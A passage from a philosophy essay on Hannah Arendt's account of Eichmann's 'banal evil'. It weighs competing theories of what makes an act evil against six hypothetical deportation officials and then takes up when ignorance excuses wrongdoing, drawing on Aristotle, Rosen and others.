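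Of the six officials, the hater and the believer have special intent, because both want to destroy the people on the list for who they are. The careerist doesn't, because he would be just as content if the passengers lived. On a strict reading he has taken part in murder or extermination but has not committed genocide himself, though a court could still convict him of aiding it. In 2004 appeals judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić of aiding genocide for his part in the Srebrenica massacre. They found that he had known of other officers' genocidal intent without sharing it.

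Arendt's Eichmann had no convictions of his own about Jews, but he had made Hitler's will his own, and Hitler wanted to destroy them. People can adopt someone else's aim for shallow reasons and still pursue it as their own, so a thoughtless man can have the special intent that genocide requires. He does not have to know that destroying a people is wrong. Someone who believes it is right clearly has the intent, so even genocide does not require what Arendt called intent to do wrong.

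### Guilt without a guilty mind

At the end of the Epilogue, Arendt wrote the speech she thought the judges should have dared to make to Eichmann. In it, they say that the court is concerned only with what he did, and not with "the possible noncriminal nature of your inner life". They grant, for the sake of argument, that only misfortune made him a willing instrument of mass murder. But he still carried out and supported a policy of not wanting to share the earth with the Jewish people and several other peoples. The judges conclude that no member of the human race could therefore want to share the earth with him, and that this is the only reason he must hang.

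Luban reads Arendt as basing Eichmann's guilt on something other than a subjective guilty mind. He argues that if courts are to punish the moral chameleons who serve a criminal state, the basis for punishment "must somehow be severed from subjective mens rea".

Arendt's replacement for it is less clear. She called Eichmann an enemy of humankind, an old term for pirates. She also quoted the legal scholar Yosal Rogat on the ancient belief that a great crime offends nature and makes the earth cry out for vengeance. She wrote that we reject such ideas as barbaric, and then called them the supreme justification for the death penalty. Luban concludes that she never found a satisfactory account of objective guilt. He also worries about the consequences of looking for one, because jurists distrust a judge who convicts on the monstrosity of the deed alone, and people can easily come to see an "enemy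 of humankind" as a monster to destroy.

Berkowitz denies that Arendt wanted vengeance. In a notebook she began in 1950, Arendt wrote that a wrong is a burden on the wrongdoer's shoulders but does not poison his soul. Others then have to decide whether they can accept a world that contains it. They can reconcile themselves to most wrongs, but there are a few about which they can only say that they ought not to have happened. Berkowitz thinks the judges should have condemned Eichmann for this reason, making a political judgment outside the law. His argument may explain why people could not bear to live with Eichmann, but it doesn't show that Eichmann deserved to die. People might also refuse to live with a madman who kills without understanding what he is doing.

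Arendt's speech gives no grounds for hanging the deceived official, even though his train took a thousand people to their deaths just as the hater's did. She calls Eichmann a willing instrument who actively supported a policy of mass murder, and nobody can willingly support a policy he has never heard of. So the deed alone is not enough. Arendt discarded base motives and the awareness of doing wrong, but she kept knowledge and willingness, which is roughly what the lawyer asked for. Her break with ordinary criminal law is therefore smaller than she and Luban suppose.

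The moral question remains, because a legal rule can be unfair to someone who was unable to see that he was doing wrong. One answer is that failing to think is itself the fault. Luban (2026) titles a chapter of *Powers of Judgment* "Thoughtlessness as culpability", and Formosa worked out a similar answer twenty years earlier.

### Was he really unable to think?

Formosa begins *Moral Responsibility for Banal Evil* from the view that normal adults are responsible for what they do unless they have an excuse, such as a gun to the head, or are exempt from moral demands, as children are. Eichmann might be exempt either because Nazi rule made thinking impossible for everyone or because he personally could not have thought under any government.

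Arendt gives some support to the idea that Nazi rule was to blame for Eichmann's inability to think. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* she argued that terror cuts people off from one another, while ideology replaces their experience with a rigid logic, until they lose the capacity for thought. Formosa points out that she was describing the goal of total domination, which the Nazis never fully reached. They came closest in the camps, with the prisoners whom the Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi called "the drowned", silent men in whose eyes he saw no trace of a thought. Levi's training as a chemist brought him lighter work and a little more food, which was enough to keep him thinking. He wrote that he and others like him still had the power to refuse consent. Eichmann was far freer than Levi. He could have resigned or asked for other duties, as many Nazis did without being killed for it.

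Formosa draws on *The Life of the Mind* to argue that nothing in Eichmann's own mind prevented him from thinking. Arendt calls thinking "an ever-present faculty in everybody" in that book, but also says that anyone, including clever people, can be unable to think. She must therefore be using "inability" in an odd sense, to mean a failure to use the faculty. Eichmann was unable to think in roughly the way a rude man is unable to listen. He could have thought, so he is responsible for the moral ignorance that resulted from his failure to do so.

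This answers the charge that Arendt made Eichmann a moral idiot, but it doesn't quite fit her words. In 1971 she called his inability to think "quite authentic", which is a strange way to describe something he could have ended at any moment. Having a faculty also doesn't guarantee that a person can use it when he needs it. Almost everyone can learn to swim, but a man who never learned cannot rescue a drowning child, and if we blame him at all, we blame him for not having learned.

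*Ethics for Dark Times* (MacLeod, 2010) discusses another of Beatty's objections. Arendt said that thinking yields no positive results because it dissolves fixed beliefs without replacing them. Beatty inferred that thinking has no necessary connection with respect for other people. If Beatty is right, Eichmann might have thought hard and still organized the same deportations.

Formosa replies that dissolving beliefs is enough, because the supposed justifications for genuine evils do not survive examination. He adds that even if thinking sometimes fails in a corrupt society, Eichmann had not undergone the systematic indoctrination or complete isolation that might excuse a belief in genocide. MacLeod concedes that Arendt's 1971 essay is unpersuasive by itself and looks for the missing step in her lectures on Kant. On this interpretation, critical thinking makes people impartial, which allows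 them to judge well. But this makes thinking a harder skill as well as a better safeguard, so it is less obvious that everyone can do it.

### Choosing to obey

Clarke, who complained that Arendt's portrait left Eichmann blameless, also supplied much of the solution. Kant called people autonomous when they act on principles they give themselves, and heteronomous when they take their principles from elsewhere, such as their desires or other people. Clarke notes that in Kant's early ethics this made all wrongdoers heteronomous, so nobody could hold them morally responsible. Kant later revised his account of the will and described evil as acting on an evil principle that one has freely adopted.

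Eichmann does not seem to have adopted such a principle. Clarke therefore proposes a kind of evil that Kant did not describe, in which a person freely lets others decide for him and they lead him into evil. On this account Eichmann gave up his autonomy but remained free, because he could have started judging for himself again at any moment.

Formosa accepts this and cites Eichmann's own notes in support. Eichmann wrote that he had found obedience easy since childhood, and that a life of taking orders is very comfortable because it "reduces to a minimum one's need to think". He had good reason to stress his obedience, so the notes are weak evidence about his past. But they do not help his defence, because someone who cannot think gains nothing from having less need to think.

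Obedience does little harm under a decent government. Eichmann complained that subjects of a good government are lucky and that he had not been. Formosa answers that it is negligent to leave something as important as one's morals to luck. Eichmann also made this choice repeatedly. He could not have known where it would lead when he joined the SS, but he went on obeying after he had seen the ditch at Chelmno. If Arendt was right about the transport he diverted to Lodz, he was still capable of preferring the less murderous of two options in the autumn of 1941.

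Arendt also thought that "obedience" was the wrong word for what Eichmann did. She argued that an adult who is said to obey a government in fact supports it. A leader becomes helpless when enough followers refuse to cooperate, whereas a slave who refuses only becomes helpless himself. This is why she wrote, in the sentence she imagined a court passing on Eichmann, that politics is not like the nursery. The American Interest (2014) notes that she rejected Milgram's view that people who obey within a bureaucracy are less responsible for what they do.

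For a related reason, Arendt rejected the excuse that Eichmann had been a cog. *The Ethics of Eichmann's Defense* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2016) recounts how she compared him to a criminal who cites crime statistics to show that somebody would have died in that place anyway. Even if the statistics are correct, a man who relies on them is no longer speaking as someone who could have acted differently.

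Formosa derives two duties from this. The strict one is never to take part in evil or support it by obeying, and the looser one is to fight evil in proportion to one's power. Eichmann failed in both, though he could have met the strict duty just by no longer taking part.

### The man who was nobody

Arendt also wrote that people like Eichmann are nobody, and Formosa thinks she meant it literally. For her, human beings become persons only by acting in public and starting something new or, in her later writings, by thinking. The modern jobholder, who functions automatically and does what everyone does, is not a person in this sense. But we hold persons responsible, not things, so if Eichmann was not a person, we cannot blame him.

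Formosa finds equally strange results in Arendt's account of forgiveness. Arendt believed we forgive what someone did for the sake of who he is, and she concluded that "in rootless evil there is no person left whom one could ever forgive". Eichmann would then be as unforgivable for lying to his superiors about his working hours as for sending people to Auschwitz, because in both cases there would be no person to forgive. Her account of respect is more dangerous. She thought we owe respect to persons, so if jobholders are nobodies, most people in a modern society have no claim to it. The Nazis had shown what can happen to people whom others consider unworthy of respect.

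Formosa answers that Eichmann lacked character, not personhood. He takes the idea from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* that someone whose desires are not his own has no more character than a steam engine. This lack of character made Eichmann shallow and helps explain his crimes. But he still freely chose to follow others, so we can blame him for what he did.

Not everyone who does evil banally lacks character. A thoughtful person may never have examined some area of his life. Formosa suggests eating meat and ignoring poverty abroad as possible examples, if those are evils. He also cites Franz Stangl, the commandant of Treblinka, who said he could live only by compartmentalising his thinking.

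Arendt may not have meant "nobody" as strictly as Formosa supposes. Luban quotes her saying that a trial turns all the cogs in the machinery back into perpetrators, and so into human beings, and she wrote her imagined death sentence as a speech to Eichmann. She loses little by accepting Formosa's correction, since her reasons for hanging Eichmann do not depend on his being nobody.

Tomaino builds on Formosa's correction but wants a sliding scale, on which responsibility increases with independent reasoning and decreases with coercion. It makes sense to blame people less when they were coerced. Blaming them less because they didn't reason is harder to defend. An official who never thought about his orders would deserve less blame than one who thought about them and carried them out anyway, which would give officials a good reason not to start thinking.

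### Did he deceive himself?

The Kant scholar Henry Allison argues that Eichmann deceived himself. People can cheat when they apply Kant's categorical imperative by leaving whatever makes the act wrong out of the rule they are testing. In Allison's account, Eichmann thought about duty and orders but wilfully ignored the fact that he was dealing with human beings.

Formosa objects that Allison applies this diagnosis to the Nazis as a whole, when no single explanation could fit them all. He also thinks it is wrong about Eichmann, because self-deception takes some thought. A person has to recognise at some level that he may be doing wrong before he can hide it from himself, and the question never seriously arose for Eichmann. Formosa rejects weakness of will for the same reason. It may describe the Milgram volunteers who were deeply torn about continuing, but Eichmann was not.

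Eichmann's story about the railway station at Lvov fits Allison's diagnosis better. What he had seen at Minsk troubled him, and he was glad to be rid of the thought. It may not have been a moral thought, since a squeamish man can feel sick at a shooting he approves of. Formosa could also appeal to the hypothetical Eichmann\*, but few people could see what Eichmann saw without questioning it.

In *Thoughtlessness and resentment*, Schupmann (2014) bases blame partly on Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of "bad faith", which is close to Allison's idea. People in bad faith hide their own freedom from themselves, for instance by treating a role as if it left them no choice. Schupmann combines this with the philosopher P. F. Strawson's work on reactive attitudes, such as resentment, through which people hold one another responsible.

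What we can blame Eichmann for depends on which diagnosis is right. If he deceived himself, he had some idea that he was doing wrong, and we can blame him for avoiding that thought, much as we blame the avoider for not making his telephone call. If it never occurred to him to ask whether he was doing wrong, we can blame him only for not using his ability to think. Anyone who doubts that he could have used it while surrounded by colleagues who all approved of the killing will still think that blame unfair.

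## Must an evil act be intended?

People deserve blame for shoplifting and for breaking promises, but hardly anyone would call either evil. Since the 1980s a number of philosophers, many prompted by Arendt, have tried to say what makes an act evil and not just wrong. They disagree most about the agent's state of mind. The most demanding accounts require him to aim at destruction for its own sake, while the least demanding require only that he should have seen the harm coming.

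These accounts lead to very different verdicts on the six officials. The philosophers did not write about these officials, so the verdicts below come from applying each definition to the case, and some are open to argument.

### Destroying what is good

In *A Theory of Evil*, the philosopher Colin McGinn gives one of the most demanding definitions of evil. He proposes that evil is "the intentional destruction of the good", where the good includes life, happiness, knowledge, freedom, friendship and beauty. The agent has to recognise something as good and act in order to destroy it. Someone who destroys it by accident, through no fault of his own, is unlucky rather than evil. McGinn doubts that most animals can do evil, because they have no concept of the good.

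He thinks his definition explains why evil shocks us more than ordinary crime. A thief wants to gain something for himself and would gladly leave his victim alone if he could get it another way. Iago wants to ruin Othello and takes risks to do it that a career criminal would find irrational.

But people commit many of the worst crimes for the sake of something else. Formosa's *A Conception of Evil* (2008) describes a kidnapper who tortures hundreds of children to get ransom money from their parents. His motive is greed, which everyone has felt, but his acts are surely evil. McGinn might answer that the torture is out of proportion. He says a robber who hits someone with a brick when twisting their arm would be enough has destroyed a good as an end in itself. But the kidnapper may have found that nothing short of torture makes the parents pay.

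McGinn's own examples also fit his definition poorly. He imagines Eva, a university administrator who dismisses a professor over a complaint she knows is false, because doing so will win her funding and political points. He calls her evil, though she ruins the professor only as a means to those gains.

The hater clearly does evil on this account. The careerist does not aim at the deaths or use them as a means, the way Eva uses the professor's ruin. McGinn could still include him through an amendment that covers people who tolerate the destruction of the good, such as "cowards, toadies, and the morally numb". The believer is harder to place. When a reader asked about people who do harm with good intentions, McGinn replied that someone who is stupid but well-meaning has no evil motives, whereas an ideologue has them unconsciously and deceives himself about them. So the believer does evil only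 if he has unconscious evil motives behind his sense of duty, and McGinn gives no test for whether he does.

Marcus Singer (2004) is nearly as strict. In *The Concept of Evil*, he says that an evil act must come from the motive to do something horrendously wrong that causes immense suffering. He concludes that "one cannot do something evil by accident or through thoughtlessness", which contradicts Arendt. In the next paragraph, though, he says that a terrible act is not evil if the agent neither intended the harm nor could reasonably have foreseen it. This suggests that foreseeable harm might be enough, but harm that someone merely ought to have foreseen could hardly come from a motive to cause it.

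### Taking pleasure in doing wrong

Hillel Steiner defines evil by the agent's feelings. Todd Calder's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition: evil acts are "wrong acts that are pleasurable for their doer". Steiner wanted a quality that every evil act has and ordinary wrongs completely lack, and he thought pleasure was the only one needed.

Pleasure is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a wrong act evil. Calder imagines a serial killer who tortures his victims and feels nothing, which hardly makes his acts less evil. Luke Russell points out that someone can enjoy telling a white lie. Steiner's wording is also too loose, because it could include the careerist, who enjoys his promotion, and the incurious official, who may enjoy a clear desk. Steiner must mean pleasure in the wrong itself, but then only the hater does evil among the six cases.

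### Wanting the harm, or something that brings it

On Calder's account, an evildoer need not take pleasure in someone's serious harm but must desire either the harm or a state of affairs that cannot exist without it, for the sake of an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if achieving it with the harm would leave the world no better than avoiding the harm and missing the goal. For example, a promotion is an unworthy goal if getting it requires a thousand deaths.

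In *Is evil just very wrong?* (2013), Calder argues that evil requires such a desire as part of his case that it differs in kind from other wrongs. Philosophers had usually tested this by asking whether every evil act has some property that no ordinary wrong has. Calder thinks this test is too strict and asks only whether the two concepts share all their essential properties. He argues that they don't, because an evildoer must intend serious harm, while people can wrongly lie, cheat or take risks without intending any.

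Hallie Liberto and Fred Harrington loosened the test further. Altruistic and heroic acts both help others at some sacrifice to the agent, but an act is more altruistic the more it is done for others' sake, and more heroic the greater the sacrifice. They suggest that evil and wrongness might differ in the same way, if the degree of harm affected how evil an act is but not how wrong it is. If they are right, evil could be a distinct concept even if evil acts required no special intention.

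The phrase about inconsistent states of affairs covers the careerist, who doesn't want anyone dead but wants a full train to reach the camp. Given what the guards do there, that is inconsistent with the passengers' survival. Read literally, the phrase would also cover the deceived official, who wants the train to reach the camp too. Calder avoids this problem in his account of evil character by asking what the agent correctly believes, or would correctly believe if he were not deceiving himself. If the same condition applies to acts, the deceived official does not do evil, but the avoider does if his ignorance amounts to self-deception. The believer also does evil, because whether a goal is unworthy doesn't depend on what the agent thinks of it.

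Recklessness is the weak point of Calder's theory. Suppose a mine owner knows that a shaft may collapse on two hundred men and sends them down anyway, because props cost money. He doesn't want anyone hurt, and his goal of saving money is consistent with everyone coming up alive. By Calder's definition, then, he does no evil even if all two hundred die, and many people would disagree with that conclusion.

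### Silenced reasons

Eve Garrard explains evil by something the evildoer lacks. Her theory depends on the idea that one reason can silence another, so that the other stops being a reason at all rather than merely being outweighed. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond, the need to save her silences the wish to keep one's clothes clean. An evildoer's concern for her clothes instead silences the child's need, so she gives the child's life no weight in deciding what to do.

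This theory explains why evil acts horrify us without requiring the evildoer to feel hatred or pleasure, and of all the theories it comes closest to Arendt's picture of Eichmann. Adam Morton and Laurence Thomas hold related views, on which the evildoer lacks the inhibitions that stop most people from considering such acts.

Russell and Calder object that Garrard's condition is too easy to escape. Suppose a man on the bank feels a slight urge to rescue the child, but not enough to get his trousers wet. The urge shows that his reason to save her is not completely silent, so on Garrard's theory he does no evil by letting her drown. It would be strange if so faint a feeling decided whether his act was evil. *A Conception of Evil* adds the opposite case of a sadist who is fully aware of his victims' suffering. Part of his thrill comes from knowingly crossing a line, so he needs to recognize the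 normal reasons against torture.

On this view, the careerist does evil if the deaths mean nothing to him, but not if they sometimes trouble him. The same is true of the believer. The avoider probably does not do evil, because he would not try so hard to avoid learning the passengers' fate if it meant nothing to him. Neither the incurious official nor the deceived official does evil, because neither has noticed a reason that could be silent in him.

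In a 2011 book on capital punishment, Matthew Kramer argues that evil acts come from sadism, heartlessness or recklessness. The mine owner's act now counts as evil, and so does that of the avoider, who suspects the truth and signs anyway. The careerist is clearly heartless, and the believer probably is too. The incurious official isn't reckless, because he suspects nothing. He might count as heartless, but only if he ignored the papers because he didn't care what happened to the passengers.

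Formosa objects that people also do evil out of anger or fear, and that no list of motives will ever be complete. If Kramer's list grows with each new example, it no longer explains what the motives on it have in common.

### Harm that the agent should have foreseen

Claudia Card starts from the harm to victims and, in her final wording, defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". A harm is intolerable if it makes its victims' lives not worth living from their own standpoint. According to *The Atrocity Paradigm*, a review of her 2002 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she took atrocities as her model because they are uncontroversially evil, deserve attention first, and show the main features of evil most clearly.

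Card deliberately left motives out of her theory because she wanted it to help relieve suffering, and perpetrators of atrocities have all sorts of motives. In an interview with the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2001), she said that the wrongdoing behind an evil can be "negligent, reckless, unscrupulous or callous from indifference". Of these theories, hers allows for the widest range of evil through ignorance. It covers the incurious official, because any reasonable reader of the papers he initialled would have understood what was happening.

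The most difficult case for Card's definition comes from *A Conception of Evil*. Dave, who normally never drinks, learns that his closest friend has died, gets very drunk in a bar and drives home. Another car swerves to avoid him and hits a tree, killing a family of five. The next day he is overcome with guilt. The harm is extreme, anyone could have foreseen it, and Dave has no excuse. Card's definition therefore seems to make his act evil, but many people would call it very wrong without calling it evil.

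Card has a partial answer, because she defines evils as harms. She can call the family's deaths an evil without calling Dave malicious, and she allows that people who commit the same wrong without an excuse may deserve different degrees of blame depending on their reasons. But then the word "evil" no longer expresses the extreme condemnation of the agent that made it worth defining. *Confronting Evils*, a review of her 2010 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, similarly argues that malevolence and extraordinariness are most of what people ordinarily mean by evil, so readers may wonder why they need the concept once Card has removed both.

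Russell's theory looks simpler still, since he treats evil as just extreme wrongdoing. He supports this by pointing to malicious acts that aren't evil, such as insulting a bus driver out of spite. Crofts (2022) quotes the full definition in a review of Russell's book *Being Evil*. An evil act must be a wrong that does extreme harm to at least one individual, and the wrongdoer must be "fully culpable for that harm in its extremity". Russell also includes acts suitably connected to such harm, such as failed attempts.

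Crofts objects that including attempts shifts the emphasis from the harm to the agent's state of mind. She also asks about companies that do a little harm to many people, for instance by polluting, since no single victim has to suffer extreme harm.

Full culpability is a demanding requirement. The incurious official is negligent, and most people think negligence is less culpable than knowledge, so he probably isn't fully culpable for a thousand deaths. Russell requires no special motive, but he allows for less evil through ignorance than Card does. His verdict on the avoider depends on whether willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge.

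In *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity* (2013), Formosa tries to keep Card's openness without her verdict on Dave. For an act to be evil, he requires that the agent be responsible for a very significant harm and act very badly, judging by the agent's motive, how far the agent planned and foresaw the harm, and how extreme or gratuitous it was. Evildoers may act purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, but the closer an act is to purposeful, the more likely it is to be evil. This view is sensible, and it explains why Eichmann's acts can be evil without hatred. But Formosa gives no rule for weighing the factors, so his theory doesn't settle how to judge the incurious official.

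### The verdicts

The table shows whether each official does evil by signing the order.

| Theory | Hater | Careerist | Avoider | Incurious official | Deceived official | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGinn: destroying the good as such | Yes | Only by tolerating it | Doubtful | No | No | If self-deceived |
| Steiner: pleasure in wrongdoing | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Calder: desire for harm, unworthy goal | Yes | Yes | If self-deceived | No | No | Yes |
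| Garrard: silenced reasons | Probably | If the deaths count for nothing with him | Probably not | No | No | If the deaths count for nothing with him |
| Kramer: sadism, heartlessness, recklessness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Card: foreseeable intolerable harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless he has an excuse |
| Russell: extreme culpable wrong | Yes | Yes | If fully culpable | Probably not | No | If fully culpable |

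Only Steiner's theory clearly implies that the careerist does no evil, and it is the least plausible of the seven. So most of these philosophers agree with Arendt that a person can do evil without a wicked motive of the traditional kind. They differ much more over ignorance of the facts. Only Card's definition plainly covers an official who suspects nothing. Kramer's extends to one who suspects, and Calder's to one who hides the truth from himself. Moral ignorance is less of an obstacle to calling an act evil, and for Calder the believer's conviction does not affect whether his goal is unworthy.

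These verdicts are only as reliable as the intuitions behind the theories, which can be uncertain. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze holds that a man who kills his wife and her lover in a fit of jealousy does wrong but not evil, while a Nazi who forces a religious Jew to spit on the Torah does evil. In 2008 Formosa argued that his theory could account for both judgments, but by 2013 he wasn't sure he shared either.

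Still, the incurious official doesn't seem to be in quite the same position as Dave. Dave made one terrible decision on the worst day of his life, whereas the official initialled papers throughout an ordinary working week. It also matters why he never asked. If he would have read the papers carefully had the passengers been his countrymen, his negligence expresses contempt for these passengers and can plausibly be called evil. If he is equally careless with papers about coal and cattle, Card's verdict looks too harsh.

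### Why a blameless accident isn't evil

No theory in the table condemns the deceived official. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports universal agreement that an evildoer must be morally responsible for what he does. It shows how ignorance can excuse with a case from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, in which a shot fired into the bushes on a country estate kills a man nobody had reason to think was there.

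Formosa explains that even theories centred on harm need this condition, because calling an act evil is the harshest moral condemnation there is, and that makes no sense if nobody is responsible for the act. If someone who is insane kills several people, the deaths are horrifying, but Formosa would class them with deaths in a natural disaster.

Card's definition of evil requires that the harm be reasonably foreseeable and that the wrong behind it be inexcusable. The deceived official's act meets neither condition, since any careful person would have been deceived too. Harm alone is therefore not enough for evil on Card's theory. The agent must also be at fault, but someone who neither intended nor foresaw the harm can be at fault for not foreseeing it. The encyclopedia's summary, that evildoers must "intend or foresee" their victims' suffering, is too strict to fit her view.

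### Acts, persons and institutions

McGinn and Card disagree less than they seem to, because they are largely talking about different things. McGinn describes an evil agent and what he wants, while Card describes an evil, by which she means a harm that came about in a certain way. In all six versions of the story, guards who have no excuse kill a thousand people, so an evil in Card's sense takes place in each. This includes the version with the deceived official, who contributes to the evil without doing evil himself. McGinn could accept this, since he too thinks the guards do evil.

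Calder also distinguishes doing evil from being complicit in it. Since 2022 he has argued that an evildoer must be close to the victim or to the harm, whether socially, physically or through his own agency. Someone with a weaker connection can at most be complicit. A ministry official who signs the order to send a train to the camp is physically far from it, but he may be close enough through his own agency. The judges in Jerusalem would probably have dismissed the question of whether he was close enough, since they held that responsibility generally increases with distance from the killing.

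Whether a person is evil is a separate question from whether their act is. Singer, though strict about motives, says that a person can do something evil without being evil, because judging a person requires considering their whole life. For Formosa, an evil person is one who repeatedly does or intends evil and has not reformed. He borrows an example from Thomas of a Nazi who commits many atrocities, escapes to America, makes a fortune and lives in poverty for fifty years while giving the money anonymously to Jewish charities. This man was evil in 1945 but perhaps was no longer evil by 1995.

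Other accounts are based on what a person is disposed to do. Daniel Haybron reserves the term "evil" for people who are almost never moved by the good, but he admits that even Hitler might not qualify. Russell counts as evil only those with a strong disposition to do evil when nobody is deceiving, threatening or pressuring them. He wants to exclude Milgram's volunteers, most of whom would never have shocked anyone without an experimenter present.

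Whether Arendt's Eichmann was an evil person depends on which test we use. On her account he was a conformist who would have lived harmlessly under a decent government, so by Russell's test he may have done evil on a vast scale without being an evil person. By Formosa's test he was an evil person, because he did evil repeatedly and made no attempt to reform in the almost twenty years after the war. Nobody in this dispute needs to deny that his acts were evil. Much of the resistance to "banal evil" comes from the assumption that only evil people do evil things, which few of these philosophers defend.

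The same distinction between evil people and evil acts rules out some apparent examples of evil acts that cause no harm. De Wijze thinks it would be evil to torture a lifelike robot that one knows to be unconscious. Calder replies that the torturer may well be an evil person, but has not committed an evil act if nothing suffers.

Intent matters least for practices and institutions, which have no intentions in the ordinary sense. Card calls a social practice evil if its normal operation foreseeably produces intolerable harm without justification or excuse. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, she changed "culpable" to "inexcusable" in her definition to cover evils that many people commit together. Slavery and genocide clearly qualify. Beit-Arie (2024) argues in *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?* that climate change does too, although hardly anyone drives a car in order to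 harm the climate.

Card's test also led her to call marriage and motherhood evil institutions, because they foreseeably trap some people with their abusers. Calder thinks this goes too far. He calls an institution evil only if intolerable harm is essential to it, as it is to genocide but not to marriage. A deportation system whose purpose is murder is evil by either test, even if some of its workers have been thoroughly deceived.

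### Doing without the word

Some philosophers and historians would rather give up the concept of evil. Philip Cole argues that people use the word when they have run out of explanations. Two ten-year-old English boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, tortured and murdered the two-year-old James Bulger, while other boys with similar upbringings did little harm. Calling the killers evil seems to explain the difference, but Cole thinks that anyone who does so is either appealing to supernatural forces or admitting that the difference is a mystery. The historian Inga Clendinnen likewise thinks that people who use the word merely dismiss what they claim to describe.

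Sceptics also think the word "evil" is dangerous. Calling someone evil invites the harshest punishments, and some people will take it to mean that the person is inhuman or beyond reform. When President George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil", he probably made peaceful relations with Iraq, Iran and North Korea less likely. Nietzsche went further and argued that the weak invented the concept out of resentment, to take revenge on their oppressors.

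Card replied that people also abuse "right" and "wrong", and nobody proposes to abolish those words. She thought the concept of evil helps people deal with the worst wrongs first. Garrard and David McNaughton defend "evil" as the name for wrongs to which we respond with moral horror, and they object to questioning the word when victims of atrocities use it. *Speak no Evil?* (2013), a reply to them, argues that the idea of evil agency should have no role in moral, psychological or political theory.

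The sceptics are right that the word "evil" explains little. Calling Eichmann evil adds nothing to what we know from the record about his ambition, beliefs or obedience. The table also gives the sceptics some support, since seven philosophers could know exactly what the six officials wanted, knew and overlooked and still disagree about which of them did evil. But Card's and Formosa's theories do not depend on the existence of demons, and victims are entitled to a word for what other people did to them. A sceptic who drops the word would still have to decide how much to blame the incurious official for never reading his papers, and whether the avoider deserves the same punishment as the careerist.

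## When does not knowing excuse?

The incurious official and the deceived official would both say in their defence that they did not know what would happen to the passengers. Most people would accept this from the deceived official, who asked for reports and went to look, but not from the incurious official, who had the evidence on his desk. Philosophers have found this difference hard to justify. A few have concluded that people who do wrong in ignorance rarely deserve blame, however careless they were.

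### Aristotle on ignorance

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that people praise and blame voluntary actions but pardon involuntary ones. An action is involuntary if it happens by force or because of ignorance about the particulars of the situation, such as what the person is doing, to whom, or with what tool. His examples include a man who sets off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked, and someone who gives a patient a drink to save him but kills him with it. Aristotle does not excuse people for not knowing what they should and should not do, since he thinks that kind of ignorance makes people wicked.

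Aristotle distinguishes acting because of ignorance from merely acting in ignorance. A drunk, or a man in a rage, may not know what he is doing, but he does it because of the drink or the rage.

Regret matters too. Aristotle calls an act done because of ignorance involuntary if the person is sorry afterwards, and only "not voluntary" if he isn't. A later feeling can't change what kind of act it was, but it may be good evidence of what the person would have done if he had known. On Guerrero's definition in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), someone acts from ignorance of a fact only if he would have acted differently had he believed it. Suppose the hater's superiors show him the model village, he signs believing that the passengers will live, and he is delighted when he learns the truth. His ignorance gives him little claim to the sympathy we owe the deceived official.

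Later in Book 3, Aristotle adds that lawmakers punish ignorance itself when the person is responsible for it. They double the penalties for drunken offenders, who could have stayed sober. They also punish people who are ignorant through carelessness, because they could have taken care. The incurious official seems to belong to this second group.

Aristotle anticipates the excuse that a man may be the sort of person who doesn't take care. He answers that people make themselves careless by living carelessly. A patient who became ill by ignoring his doctor can't recover just by wishing to, but he could have avoided the illness, just as a man who drops a stone can't call it back but could have held on to it. Aristotle concedes, though, that the gradual growth of a character is no more obvious than the progress of an illness. If the incurious official never noticed that he was becoming careless,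 it isn't clear when he should have stopped.

### Four things to be aware of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes four things a person may need to be aware of to be blameworthy for an act. In its example, John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a wall button that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm.

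John may need to be aware of what he is doing in the sense that matters. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he knows that he is pressing a button but not that he is starting a treadmill. He may also need to be aware of the consequences. Some philosophers think he must foresee a broken arm, others think he need only foresee that somebody might get hurt, and many think it is enough that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. He may need to be aware of the act's moral significance too, either by believing that it is wrong or, on another view, just by being aware of what makes it wrong, such as that it will hurt Mary. He may also need to believe that he has an alternative. The philosopher Neil Levy requires this, but Carolina Sartorio doesn't, because someone can believe he has no choice without that belief affecting his decision.

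Awareness here does not have to amount to knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man named Dorfman who buys arsenic to poison his wife. The chemist is notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so Dorfman has no good reason to trust him. This time the arsenic is real, and Mrs Dorfman dies. Dorfman believes but does not strictly know that he is giving her poison, yet he is as guilty as if he knew. For this reason, many philosophers use "ignorance" to mean the lack of a true belief.

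The incurious official and the deceived official both know that they are signing an order for a train, but neither is aware that he is sending a thousand people to their deaths, which is what makes the act wrong. Eichmann was aware of both the act and its consequences. If he was unaware of anything, it was that the act was wrong, or perhaps that he could do something else, since he claimed he was no longer master of his own deeds.

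### The regress argument

Most people accept that someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant. In 1997 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman published an argument that starts from this principle, and Rosen and Levy later developed their own versions. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, illustrates the principle with Ed, who walks through a wood without realising that it is private. Ed is to blame for trespassing if the boundary is well marked and he was negligent in missing the signs, but not if he watched for signs and still missed them.

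Rosen points out that Ed could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office before he set out. But nobody expects that of a walker, so whether his ignorance excuses him depends on what he had a duty to find out, not on what he could have found out. How easily he could have learned the truth doesn't settle it either. If someone had slipped a map of the property lines into his backpack without telling him, he would only have had to open the backpack, but he would have had no reason to look. The incurious official's papers were just as close to hand, but he knew they were there and it was his job to deal with them.

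It is difficult to explain what makes someone blameworthy for being ignorant. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, works through the argument with another of Rosen's cases. A surgeon orders type B blood for a patient with type A. She is mistaken about his type because she failed to double-check his chart just before the operation, which standard practice requires.

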